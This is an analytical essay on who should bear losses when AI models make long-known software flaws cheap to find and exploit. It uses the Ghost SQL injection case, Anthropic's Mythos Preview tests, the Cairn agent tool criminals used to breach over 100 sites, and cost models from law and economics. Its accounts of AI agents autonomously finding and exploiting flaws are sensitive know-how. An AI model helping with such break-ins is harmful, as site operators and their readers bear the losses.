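# Who should pay when AI makes known classes of software flaws cheap to exploit

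## The flaws, the parties and the kinds of liability

Software liability is legal responsibility for the harm done when someone breaks into a computer system through a flaw in its software. Lawyers and engineers have argued about it for almost as long as companies have sold programs. *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate*, by DFRLab, a research group at the US think tank the Atlantic Council, surveys 123 pieces of writing going back to 1967. The debate revived in the United States in 2023, when the White House took up software liability in its National Cybersecurity Strategy.

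AI models can now cheaply find many well-understood flaws and write the code to exploit them, so break-ins that used to be unlikely have become worth planning for. Someone bears the resulting losses even if no case ever reaches court. It could be the business that sold the flawed software, the organization that ran it, the company whose AI model made the attack cheap, or the people whose data or money the attacker took.

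### A class of flaw and a single vulnerability

Security engineers catalogue individual flaws and types of flaw separately. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives a number to each vulnerability, which is a single flaw in one product that an attacker can use. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) gives a number to each type of error that produces such flaws. *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge*, a history by MITRE, the nonprofit that runs CWE, describes a forerunner that sorted more than 1,500 recorded vulnerabilities into about 290 types. CWE went public in 2006, and *CWE List Version 5.0* has 956 entries. A known class of flaw is a type of error that engineers have documented for years and know how to prevent.

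SQL injection is the standard example. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A program has this flaw when it pastes a user's text into a database command, so that the database may treat the text as part of the command. An attacker can then read or change data that the program should have protected. The remedy is a prepared statement, which keeps the command and the user's text separate. *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert from the FBI and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, traces prepared statements to 2004, when the makers of the MySQL database introduced them. The agencies issued the alert about 17 years after security specialists began calling such flaws "unforgivable", and after criminals had used SQL injection in a single file-transfer product to reach thousands of organizations.

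Memory-safety errors are older. In languages such as C and C++, a carelessly coded program can write past the end of the memory it reserved for an item (a buffer overflow) or keep using memory it has already released (use after free). An attacker who triggers the error may be able to crash the program or take control of it. Newer languages have built-in checks that stop most of these errors, and CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) calls switching to them the most comprehensive mitigation.

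Both classes are still common. In MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), SQL injection ranks second, out-of-bounds memory writes fifth and use after free seventh. These old classes also account for much of the damage. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) reports that CISA found most compromises in fiscal years 2024 and 2025 came from opportunistic criminals who scanned the internet for vulnerabilities already on record. Three of today's ten most common weakness types would have counted as unforgivable two decades ago.

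It would be easy to conclude that any vendor who ships such a flaw is to blame. Two complications stand in the way.

The flaws differ in how much they cost to fix. Prepared statements are cheap to use, but removing memory errors from an old product often means rewriting a large body of C or C++, which Help Net Security describes as expensive work that can take years. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) says that adopting a safer language does not require a complete rewrite, because new code can run alongside old. A vendor can therefore stop adding memory errors fairly soon, but the old ones stay in the product until someone replaces the code that contains them.

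The other objection concerns detection. Commenting on *On Software Liabilities*, a 2024 post by the security writer Bruce Schneier, Robert Thau argued that engineers may understand a defect well and still be unable to find every occurrence of it. A decent reply for SQL injection is that a vendor need not find each instance if it makes the safe method the default in its programming tools and checks every change for departures from it, as CISA and the FBI recommend. The objection is stronger for millions of lines of inherited code, though less so than before AI models made searching cheap.

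### The life of one vulnerability

Ghost is an open-source program for publishing blogs and newsletters, so anyone may read, run and modify its code. OSV's *CVE-2026-26980* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, records an SQL injection flaw in every version from 3.24.0 through 6.19.0. The entry lists one identifier for this particular flaw, CVE-2026-26980, and another for SQL injection flaws as a class, CWE-89.

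When the faulty code was new, only Ghost's own programmers could have kept it out of the product. Once the code was public, anybody could look for the flaw, including the vendor, outside researchers and criminals. Anthropic found it with its AI model Claude on February 15, 2026, and wrote to Ghost's maintainers the same day, according to its *ANT-2026-69D8H6RP · tryghost/ghost* (2026). Whoever finds a vulnerability briefly has a great deal of power over everyone else it affects, because the finder can tell the vendor privately, publish the discovery, sell it or use it.

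Ghost released a patch on February 16. Protecting sites was then mostly up to their operators, since a patch protects a site only after someone installs it. Releasing a patch also helps attackers, who can study it to learn where the flaw was. They may have started studying this one the same day. Security Affairs' *Ghost CMS flaw abused to push ClickFix attacks on hundreds of sites* reports that the malicious code carried a compilation date of February 16, but this is only suggestive, since programmers can set such dates to whatever they like.

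The attacks surfaced in early May, about eleven weeks after the patch. By May 26 researchers at the Chinese security company Qianxin had identified more than 700 affected domains, according to ThaiCERT's *Critical SQL Injection Vulnerability in Ghost CMS Exploited to Inject Malicious Scripts* (2026). SecurityWeek's *Ghost CMS Vulnerability Exploited to Hack Over 700 Websites* lists Harvard, Oxford and the search engine DuckDuckGo among the organizations whose sites the attackers compromised. Anthropic did not publish its technical account until June 3, so the attackers cannot have learned of the flaw from it.

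The operators had eleven weeks to install an update that would have closed the hole, but that doesn't settle whether they were at fault. Security Affairs classes roughly half of the affected sites as personal blogs or independent sites, and many people who run blogs have never read a security bulletin. Vendors can also take over installation from their customers. They can build in automatic updates, as CISA urges producers to do, and a vendor that runs the software on its own servers can install the patch for everyone at once. Government advice still follows the older division of work, in which customers install the patches. An earlier NSA notice on heavily exploited vulnerabilities told vendors to ship secure default settings and told the organizations using the software to patch promptly.

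DFRLab's survey found little agreement on what the legal consequences should be when a customer has not applied an available patch. Forty of the 123 pieces surveyed mention accounting for the user's conduct in a liability regime. Nine endorse it and two criticize it.

A few parties can still act during an attack. An operator with good monitoring may catch the intruder early. If the attacker is using an AI model that runs on its developer's servers, the developer may be able to refuse the request or close the account. The developer can't do either with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machine.

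### The parties, and why the attacker rarely pays

In 2003, Schneier listed the parties involved in a typical attack: the company that sold the vulnerable software, the person who wrote the attack tool, the attacker who used it, and the owner of the network. He complained that the network owner bore the entire cost.

The list needs only modest changes. The seller is the vendor, the business that makes and supplies the software. The network owner is the operator, the organization that runs the software and usually holds the data. The AI developer, which trains and releases the model, roughly takes the place of the tool's author. The one large difference is that people who write attack tools generally know what the tools are for, whereas the same AI model can help a criminal exploit a flaw or a maintainer fix it. In the Ghost case, Anthropic used its model defensively.

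Schneier's list leaves out the victim, who may be the operator but is often someone else. The Ghost attackers planted code on the hacked sites to reach the sites' readers. They used a technique called ClickFix, which relies on a fake prompt to trick visitors into running something harmful on their own computers. A reader caught that way had no contract with Ghost, probably none with the blogger, and no say in which software the blogger used or when it was updated.

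Open-source software also complicates the vendor's position. Its developers are often unpaid volunteers who make no promises about the code. Only nine of the pieces in DFRLab's survey mention putting liability on these developers, and none supports it. A company that sells a product containing open-source code is easier to hold responsible, because it chose the code and was paid for the product.

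The attacker is the most to blame for the loss but the least useful person to sue. A claimant first has to identify the attacker, and attackers work to prevent that; the group behind the Ghost campaign changed its infrastructure several times. Even an identified attacker may live in a country that will neither extradite suspects nor enforce a foreign judgment. If the attacker is a foreign state, it usually has immunity. Criminals who are brought to court have often spent or hidden the proceeds, and one break-in at a hospital can cost far more than the attacker gained from it. A prison sentence does not compensate the victim. In practice, the dispute is therefore about how to divide the loss among people who did not intend it.

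### Four ways to make someone pay

Each of the main legal routes requires different proof, and the money does not always go to the person who was hurt.

| Route | What the claimant must show | Who receives the money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence | The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, took less than reasonable care, and so caused a loss that the law recognizes | The injured party |
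| Strict liability | The product was defective and the defect caused the harm, whether or not anyone was careless | The injured party |
| Contract | The defendant broke a promise it made to the claimant, and loss followed | The other party to the contract |
| Regulatory fine | The defendant broke a legal rule (a regulator shows this, often with no need to prove a loss) | Normally the state |

Suppose a clinic buys booking software with an SQL injection flaw, and thieves copy the patients' records. To win in negligence, the clinic has to investigate how the vendor worked and show what a reasonable vendor would have done differently, such as requiring prepared statements. Under strict liability, the clinic can focus on the product. The two routes overlap, at least in US law, because judges deciding whether a design is defective may ask whether its risks were foreseeable, which brings back much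 of the argument about care. Writers on software have never settled which route is better. DFRLab counted 86 pieces that discuss both, and only seven that endorse both.

A contract claim depends on the licence, which the vendor wrote. Software licences commonly exclude most of the vendor's liability, and US courts have enforced terms that a buyer accepted by opening the package. The patients normally cannot sue under the contract because they never signed it. They may sue for negligence instead, but many US courts apply the economic loss rule and refuse negligence claims for purely financial harm.

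A regulator can act before anyone is hurt, and it can fine the vendor for selling an insecure product or the clinic for running its systems badly, but the patients may get nothing in either case. People who favour liability have different aims and often do not say which. In DFRLab's survey, 41 pieces support pushing vendors toward better security and 56 support compensating those harmed, with 25 supporting both. A large fine can push vendors toward better security without compensating anyone. The writers who wanted compensation also leaned toward strict liability, which makes sense because under negligence a victim goes unpaid whenever the vendor was careful enough.

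### Cause, prevention and ability to pay

Arguments about who should pay often conflate the questions of who caused the loss, who could have prevented it most cheaply, and who can afford it. The Ghost attacks show that the answers can differ widely.

Courts commonly start their analysis of causation by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. The attackers, the programmers who wrote the flaw and each operator who left it unpatched all caused the break-ins by this test, because the operator's site would have stayed safe if any one of them had acted differently. Courts can use the test to rule out parties whose conduct made no difference, but not to rank the rest.

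The parties do differ in how easily they could have prevented the harm, though their ranking changes over time. Before release, Ghost could have prevented it by writing one piece of code correctly. After release, it still needed only a day to produce the patch. Once the patch was out, an operator could protect a site with a routine update. Economists call the party with the least expensive precaution the cheapest cost avoider, and many would have that party bear the loss.

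Ability to pay is yet another basis for assigning liability, and the richest parties in the Ghost incident are probably Anthropic, which reported the flaw, and Harvard, whose site the attackers compromised. A rule that billed the richest party would penalize a company for reporting a flaw, and the next company to find one might keep quiet. But a liability rule still has to take ability to pay into account, because a judgment against an insolvent vendor compensates no one. It also deters poorly, since a firm that would go under at the first million-dollar claim has little reason to worry about a claim for a hundred million.

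## How much cheaper exploitation has become

When a company shipped or ran a program with an old, well-understood flaw, there used to be a fair chance that nobody would exploit it, because finding the flaw took skill and skilled attackers had better targets. If AI has made the search only slightly cheaper, the old division of losses may be tolerable, but if it has made attacks fifty times cheaper, precautions that once looked excessive become worth paying for. Evidence from 2026 suggests that the cost of attacking has fallen steeply, while the cost of defending has fallen much less evenly.

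### What Anthropic's tests found

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but chose not to release it to the public, largely because of the model's hacking ability. Selected companies and open-source developers got access through Project Glasswing. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues published the technical results the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026).

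They put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt with instructions to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, identified possible flaws, ran the program to test them, and wrote a report. Many copies of the model worked in parallel on different files, and a final copy screened out trivial reports.

A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. One was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine over the network. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could know in advance which run would succeed, so the cost of the whole search is the fairer figure. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) takes "several dozen" to mean 24 to 48, which gives at most $417 to $833 per finding.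 That excludes the cost of the people who built the test setup or checked the results.

Mythos Preview improved even more at writing exploits. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, tried several hundred times to turn a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits and succeeded twice. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which confines hijacked code, so a real attacker would have more work to do.

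The team also gave the model 100 recorded memory flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. One of the harder exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. All of these attacks require the attacker to already have an account on the machine. Even after several thousand scans, the model never broke into Linux from outside because the kernel's layered defenses stopped it.

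Most of the flaws the team describes in detail belong to known classes. A 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system is a textbook buffer overflow, in which the program copies up to 400 bytes into a 96-byte space. The model could use it to take full control of a server without a password. The model also found SQL injection flaws in web applications. But we can't infer from these examples what share of all the findings belonged to known classes, because the team concentrated on memory errors, which are easy to confirm and familiar to its members. The model also found many logic errors, where the code runs as written but allows something the designer meant to forbid, such as getting past a login page. These errors are harder to blame on a vendor's failure to use a standard remedy.

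KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two later models solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had planted no flaw in the exercise, so the models had to find their own way in. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded on December 1 by telling organizations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* states that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". That warning will make it harder for an operator to argue that a fast attack was unforeseeable.

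### A beginner with two free models

Anthropic's tests involved expert staff and a restricted model. But in *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter at the news site CyberScoop with no coding experience, found a real vulnerability in six hours with two free AI models.

One of the models, Google's Gemini Flash 3.8, suggested targeting software popular enough to matter but less closely studied than Linux, which led Otto to plugins for the website program WordPress. The flaw was a cross-site request forgery in WPIDE, a plugin that lets site administrators edit and run code on their servers and has more than 40,000 active installations. In this type of attack, the attacker tricks a logged-in administrator's browser into making changes the administrator never intended. A standard protection is a token that helps the site check where a request came from.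 Otto's report passed validation 24 hours after submission, and the flaw now has a CVE number.

Otto did not know what the relevant parts of the code were called when the search began. For this class of flaw at least, lack of skill no longer stops many people from finding one. But one success is little evidence of how often beginners fail, and attacking 40,000 sites with a flaw is a separate task from finding it.

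### Fifty dollars a break-in

The best evidence on what real attackers pay comes from control panels that criminals left unsecured on the web. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) describes how the security company NorForge found more than 20 of them. The panels belonged to people using Cairn, a free program that coordinates AI agents. The user gives Cairn a starting point and a goal, such as a website and an instruction to gain control of it. The agents record each fact they discover in a shared log and use the log to decide what to try next. A person can add hints but does not have to.

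The busiest group worked in Chinese and had more than 1,100 attack projects across 14 panels. Much of its target selection also seems to have been automated. One task covered shopping sites in four countries, and software had already confirmed that the sites would accept an order.

Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and succeeded at over 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. Successful break-ins typically took about 23 hours. The attacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. Snorre Fagerland, who wrote the NorForge account, estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of AI processing, apparently from a mixture of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models and Anthropic's Claude Code.

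That is about $4 an attempt, close to the $5 per project in Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026). Roughly one attempt in twelve succeeded, so each success cost about $50. This figure is much more useful than the $50 for the run in Anthropic's OpenBSD test because it includes the cost of failed attempts. But it is only an estimate of model usage and leaves out the attacker's servers and time.

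The attacker got in for fifty dollars, but access is not always worth much. Reuters could not establish how much data the attacker took, if any. Deere found no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information, and the appliance maker SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support material. Other campaigns did more damage. Claims Journal also describes an AI-driven campaign, documented by the security company Gambit Security in September, in which attackers breached 25 companies and stole at least 600,000 credit card records. Arghire (2026), in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, counts at least three groups misusing Cairn alone.

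Small sites were never safe from mass scanning, but the agents can also examine each one individually at little cost. In one case they found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched for related systems and found an exposed control panel. After hours of trial and error, they reported using a subtle flaw in the panel to run commands on the server. A skilled person could have done the same, but would rarely have spent a day on a small online shop.

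### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on September 22 that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Six weeks later, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month and that experts had still not observed a matching rise in exploitation.

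Then, on November 24, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. The two November statements are probably compatible, since attacks can increase substantially without keeping pace with a surge in newly found flaws. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's finding that attackers were pairing AI tools designed for authorized security testing with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. The tools worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, and they cost little to run at scale. The FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one of them, Artex, which was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission.

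None of the weaknesses that attackers exploited were new, and the NCSC concluded that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. This fits its earlier forecast that, up to 2027, AI would improve existing techniques and increase the volume of intrusions without creating new kinds of attack.

A court or an insurer would want a probability, which is hard to derive from a "marked rise". The agency also described these attacks as noisy and easy to detect, so it may be seeing a larger share of them than of quieter attacks by people. The finding about novelty is firmer, and it makes it hard for operators and vendors to blame a breach on an unknown technique. An AI developer can cite the same finding in its defense, since the attacks relied on weaknesses that somebody else had left in place.

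### Most breaches do not need a new flaw

Making flaws cheaper to find matters less if attackers have easier ways to break in. Pesoli and colleagues compare an industry count from the telecoms company Verizon with one from the security company Mandiant.

| How the attacker first got in | Verizon, 2025 edition | Mandiant, 2025 edition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploiting a vulnerability | 20% | 33% |
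| Stolen or misused credentials | 22% | 16% |
| Phishing | 16% | 14% |

The counts differ because they cover different incidents. Mandiant counts only those of its own investigations in which it could identify the method. Both editions appeared before Mythos Preview, so the share of breaches that began with an exploited vulnerability may well have risen since. But even on Mandiant's figures, two-thirds of breaches began some other way, and a rule that made vendors pay for flawed code would not have covered most of those.

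As Pesoli and colleagues stress, attackers pick the cheapest reliable route. That is often a stolen password rather than a clever exploit. AI agents have behaved similarly. When AI developers' own models reached real systems during security tests in summer 2026, most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

CISA found that attackers mostly exploit recorded vulnerabilities. But they exploit only a small fraction of these. By the end of 2025, the research company VulnCheck could confirm exploitation of only about 1% of the vulnerabilities with 2025 CVE numbers.

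More alarmingly, VulnCheck found that of the 884 vulnerabilities with first evidence of exploitation in 2025, attackers used 29% on or before the day the CVE entry appeared. This figure covers only the small share of vulnerabilities that attackers used. It also does not measure how long operators had to protect themselves, because the vendor's patch may come out before or after the CVE entry. A count of published exploits would be no better as a measure of speed, since VulnCheck warns that AI-generated exploit code of doubtful value is polluting the data people use to judge risk.

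Defenders have the same tools. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 of the bugs it fixed in Firefox 150, and rated 180 of those high severity. In April 2026 it fixed 423 Firefox security bugs from all sources. Anthropic expects defenders to benefit more in the long run because they can remove flaws before code ships. David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, expects attackers to benefit more in the short term because AI systems that defend networks on their own are not yet dependable. Mozilla's success is weak evidence against Chismon's view, because Mozilla has a large security team and years of investment in automated testing, and few software makers have either.

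### When fixing cannot keep up with finding

At the time of Anthropic's April announcement, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. This was partly because Anthropic had people check the most serious reports before sending them, so many vendors had not yet been told about their flaws. The low share still suggests that work piles up after flaws are found, in checking and patching them.

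Pesoli and colleagues describe the problem with a simple cost model. Suppose an AI system produces N reports, of which a fraction p turn out to be genuine security vulnerabilities. The cost of each fix that the software's maintainers accept is then

(G + V + R + T) / (N × p)

where G is the cost of generating the reports, V of checking them, R of preparing a patch and tests, and T of reviewing and releasing the fix. AI has driven down G most dramatically. The other terms still involve people.

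Anthropic's Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports on Firefox, and 22 of them counted as vulnerabilities, so p was about 0.2. All 112 were real bugs, according to Carlini and colleagues, so the other 90 presumably had no security significance. Nobody has published the cost of that project, but Pesoli and colleagues offer illustrative ranges. At the top of those ranges, generating the reports costs $20,000, and checking all 112 costs $56,000, at two hours each for a $250-an-hour expert. Together, that is about $3,450 per vulnerability. Making the AI 90% cheaper would lower this only to about $2,640, which is a smaller saving than halving the checking time would bring.

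Checking vulnerability reports is hardest on the volunteers who maintain much open-source software. Even a false report may force them to work through unfamiliar code and determine whether an attacker could reach it, often in their spare time. A vendor with paid staff can at least budget for the work. The model also omits the work that remains after the vendor releases a fix, when operators still have to install it.

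Attackers can study a patch to work out how to exploit the flaw it fixes. This used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks, but the AI model Mythos Preview did it from little more than a CVE number and a reference to the corrected code. Suppose attackers need 21 days to build an exploit from a patch, and an operator installs every patch 30 days after its release. The operator is exposed for nine days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the same operator is exposed for 29 days, despite being no less careful than before. An operator who installs patches within two days is exposed for at most one day.

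For flaws that already have patches, installing the patches quickly matters more than finding more flaws. But faster patching doesn't stop attackers who exploit a flaw before a patch exists. Google counted 90 flaws exploited this way in 2025, and cheaper discovery could increase that number.

### Which costs fell, and by how much

Nobody has tracked the price of a given attack from year to year, so any estimate has to compare the cost of AI with the cost of human labor. The table uses Pesoli and colleagues' assumption that expert time costs $100 to $250 an hour.

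| Task | Cost in 2026 | Approximate change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding a flaw in well-tested software | At most $417 to $833 per finding in the OpenBSD test, before checking | Large, but with no good earlier figure to compare |
| Writing an exploit for a patched flaw | Under $2,000 in one difficult Linux case | At least 50% to 95% cheaper than one to four weeks of expert work |
| Breaking into a company website | About $50 per success, including failures | Roughly 50 to 100 times cheaper than 23 hours of expert work |
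| Fixing a flaw | Several hundred to several thousand dollars for finding and checking alone, on illustrative figures | Some savings for well-staffed vendors, unmeasured for volunteers |
| Installing a patch | Depends on the operator | No measured fall |

The cost of finding a flaw with AI would pay for between two and eight hours of an expert's time. Few experts would expect to find an unknown flaw in OpenBSD in a working day, so the saving must be considerable even after adding the cost of checking.

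The estimate for websites is the least certain, because a person might have needed more or less than 23 hours and criminals do not pay consultants' rates. Even if the estimate is five times too high, break-ins have become at least ten times cheaper, and attackers can now make money from sites that were not worth attacking before.

Fixing flaws has become cheaper where a vendor can use AI to write tests and draft patches as well as to find flaws, but the work of installing patches has barely changed. A patch can break a system, so operators test it first and often wait for a quiet period to apply it. Automatic updates avoid much of that work where the vendor offers them. Elsewhere, an operator trying to follow the NCSC's advice to patch within hours may need staff on call at night and on weekends, which makes careful patching more expensive.

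## Which party can prevent the loss most cheaply

Attackers can now find and use an old flaw for very little money, while operators pay about as much as ever to install the patch. To decide who should pay for the losses, economists typically look for the rule that minimizes the total cost of accidents and of preventing them. This approach dates from the 1960s and owes most to the economist Ronald Coase and the law professor Guido Calabresi. Richard Posner recalls, in a reassessment of Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents*, that before they wrote, people thought the only economic question about accidents was how best to compensate the victims.

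### Cattle, crops and the cost of a bargain

Coase begins *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) by observing that harm runs in both directions. Letting a rancher's cattle trample a farmer's crops hurts the farmer, but restraining the cattle hurts the rancher. Similarly, a slower and more careful software release spares operators some break-ins but costs the vendor money.

In Coase's example, a fence costs $9 a year and crops sell for $1 a ton. A herd of two steers destroys three tons a year, a herd of three destroys six tons, and a herd of four destroys ten tons. A rancher who is liable for the damage will pay for the crops while the herd has three or fewer steers, and will build the fence before adding a fourth.

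Now suppose the rancher isn't liable. The farmer would pay up to $3 to have the herd cut from three steers to two, because the third steer destroys three tons of crops. Keeping that steer means giving up the $3, which is what the rancher would have paid in damages under the opposite rule. The law affects which of the two is richer, but under either rule they bargain to the same herd size, which is the cheapest solution.

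This works only if bargaining is free, an assumption Coase called "very unrealistic". People have to find each other, negotiate, write down the terms and check that everyone keeps to them. If that costs more than the bargain would save, they won't make it, and the loss stays with whichever party the law assigned it to.

Software buyers face a severe form of this problem. Suppose 10,000 operators run the same product, and a $3 million audit would spare each of them an expected loss of $20,000 a year. If they split the bill, each would pay $300, far less than the audit would save them. But each would gain slightly more by letting the other 9,999 pay, and organizing 10,000 strangers is itself expensive.

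According to *Juris Prudence*, Medema's (2014) history of Calabresi's long engagement with Coase's result, Calabresi raised both difficulties in the 1960s. He was writing about car accidents, in which drivers and pedestrians usually have no dealings with each other before the crash. A clinic's patients are in much the same position as the pedestrians, since they cannot pay a vendor they have never heard of to be careful.

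If the parties can't bargain their way to the cheapest precaution, the law can try to reach it by putting the loss on the cheapest cost avoider. Calabresi proposed this idea but allowed that the choice might not matter between commercial buyers and sellers, since either can build the risk into its prices. A bank buying software for millions of dollars may be such a buyer, because it can send in its own testers and insist on a warranty, but a blogger who downloads Ghost can do neither.

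### Buyers who cannot tell safe code from unsafe

Even a buyer who deals directly with the vendor has trouble paying for security. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) explains why, using the example of restaurants and food poisoning.

If diners know how risky each restaurant is, the law hardly needs to intervene. A restaurant with a dirty kitchen can charge less, but diners add the risk of illness to the price and go elsewhere. If diners know only the average risk, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene can't charge more, because nobody can see the difference. Without liability, every restaurant then takes too little care, even though diners are right about the average risk and have, in a sense, accepted it. Shavell concludes that courts should not let a seller in this position escape liability by arguing that the customer knew the danger.

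Most software buyers know that software gets hacked, but they can't inspect the code or easily tell a vendor that checks every database query from one that doesn't. Lawfare's *Bad Code*, a series on software liability, goes further, arguing that ordinary users have such poor security habits that nobody should rely on them to create demand for better code.

A vendor deciding how much to spend on security will count the losses that reach its own accounts and tend to ignore those that fall on strangers. Schneier argues in *Information Security and Externalities* that the best way to make a chief executive care about fixing the problem is to put pressure on the balance sheet. However, he did not want the vendor to bear all of the liability, and the costs of prevention support that position.

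### The Hand formula and 10,000 clinics

In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker's propeller and sank with a cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had left 21 hours earlier and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless in leaving it unattended.

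Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) times the size of the injury (L). Failing to take the precaution is careless if

B < P × L

The owner failed this test and could recover only two-thirds of the damage from the sinking. The formula comes from a ruling on an injured party's own precautions, and it applies to operators as readily as to vendors. Hand also observed that the danger varies with time and place, and is greater when a storm threatens or the harbor is crowded. Similarly, a vendor that never changes its practices can become careless because attackers have acquired better tools.

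Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so economists compare a precaution's cost with how much it reduces the expected loss. If x is spending on care, p(x) is the remaining probability of harm, and L is the loss if harm occurs, they look for the x that minimizes x + p(x) × L. Beyond that point, spending another dollar on care reduces the expected loss by less than a dollar.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 clinics run the same booking program and a breach at any one of them would cause $2 million of harm, including harm to patients. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume also that no other program is at risk and that a yearly audit, with the repairs that follow, removes the danger completely.

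Before AI, each clinic has a 0.1% chance of a breach in a given year, so the expected total is ten breaches and $20 million in losses. The audit costs $30 million, which is more than the expected loss, so the vendor is not obliged to do it.

After AI, the chance is 1%, which means 100 breaches and $200 million of expected loss. The same AI models have cut the cost of the audit to $3 million, so the vendor now clearly owes it. Either change would have been enough by itself. At $3 million, the audit would have cost less than the old expected loss of $20 million. A tenfold fall in the cost of the whole job, repairs included, may be optimistic, but the vendor would owe the audit even at the old price of $30 million, because that is still less than $200 million.

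Now suppose the vendor skips the audit, learns of a flaw from an outside researcher and releases a patch. Attackers study the patch, and a clinic that doesn't install it faces a 5% chance of a breach, or an expected loss of $100,000. Testing and installing the patch costs $20,000. Once the patch is out, each clinic can prevent its own loss more cheaply than anyone else can, at least when the software runs on the clinic's own servers.

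Patching is still an expensive substitute for careful coding. If all 10,000 clinics install the patch, they spend $200 million in total, more than sixty times the cost of the audit. The vendor may also be able to reduce that bill. If it spent $10 million on automatic updates and this halved the clinics' work, they would save $100 million.

Suppose the AI developer can also spend $40 million a year on a safeguard that detects hacking and blocks a fifth of the attacks. If the vendor has done nothing, the expected loss is $200 million, so the safeguard prevents $40 million of it and breaks even. If the vendor has already repaired nine-tenths of the risk, the expected loss is $20 million, so the safeguard prevents only $4 million of it but still costs $40 million.

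The vendor's $3 million audit is clearly worth doing whatever the AI developer does, because $160 million of risk would remain even with the safeguard in place. The safeguard is worth its price only if the vendor has left most of the work undone. That is a good reason to look to the vendor first.

The party that can prevent the loss most cheaply changes as a flaw moves from the vendor's code to an operator's server. It also depends on what the other parties have already done, so no fixed ranking of vendor, operator and AI developer can be right for every breach.

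Assuming that only one program is at risk understates the value of an AI developer's safeguard, which protects every program that someone might use the model to attack. If twenty programs each had $20 million of risk left after their vendors' repairs, the safeguard would prevent a fifth of the $400 million total, or $80 million, which is twice its price. But an attacker blocked by one model can switch to an open-weight one, so a safeguard that blocks a fifth of the requests may prevent far fewer than a fifth of the break-ins.

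### What if nobody knows the probabilities?

One objection is that in practice the parties don't know whether the chance of a breach is 1% or 0.1%, and a court estimating it after a breach may set it too high.

But a court needs to know only whether the probability is above the level at which a precaution pays for itself, and in the clinic example that level is very low for some precautions.

| Precaution | Yearly chance of a breach at which it breaks even | Chance assumed in the example |
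| --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor's audit at the old price | 0.15% | 0.1% before AI, 1% after |
| Vendor's audit at the new price | 0.015% | 1% |
| Clinic's installation of a patch | 1% | 5% |
| AI developer's safeguard | 1% | 1%, or 0.1% after the vendor's repairs |

At the new price, the audit is worth doing if it prevents two breaches a year among 10,000 clinics. The vendor would therefore still have a duty to do it even if the 1% estimate were sixty times too high. Installing the patch is still justified if the estimate is up to five times too high, but the safeguard is not justified if the estimate is too high at all. Not knowing the probabilities is thus a weak defense for the vendor and a much better one for the AI developer.

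The size of the loss is also uncertain, and it varies greatly between operators. At a 5% chance of a breach, spending $20,000 on a patch makes sense only if a breach would do more than $400,000 of harm. A breach at a hospital would easily do that much. A breach of a hobbyist's blog would do less, but updating a blog also usually costs far less than $20,000.

Calabresi's *Optimal Deterrence and Accidents* offers a more general answer to uncertainty. It proposes requiring prevention where it is certainly worthwhile, and elsewhere giving the incentive to prevent losses to whichever group is best suited to decide whether prevention is worthwhile. Known classes of flaw include both kinds of case. Prepared statements cost so little that a regulator could require them in new code. It is harder to decide whether to rewrite an old product in a memory-safe language, and the vendor can decide this better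 than a judge because it knows the code and can scan it. Making the vendor pay for breaches that result from its decision gives it a strong incentive to decide correctly.

Someone still has to identify the best decision-maker. The vendor knows more about the flaws, while the operator knows what data is at stake. But a court or legislature can make this choice once for a whole type of product, which is easier than judging every precaution in every case.

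### When attackers respond

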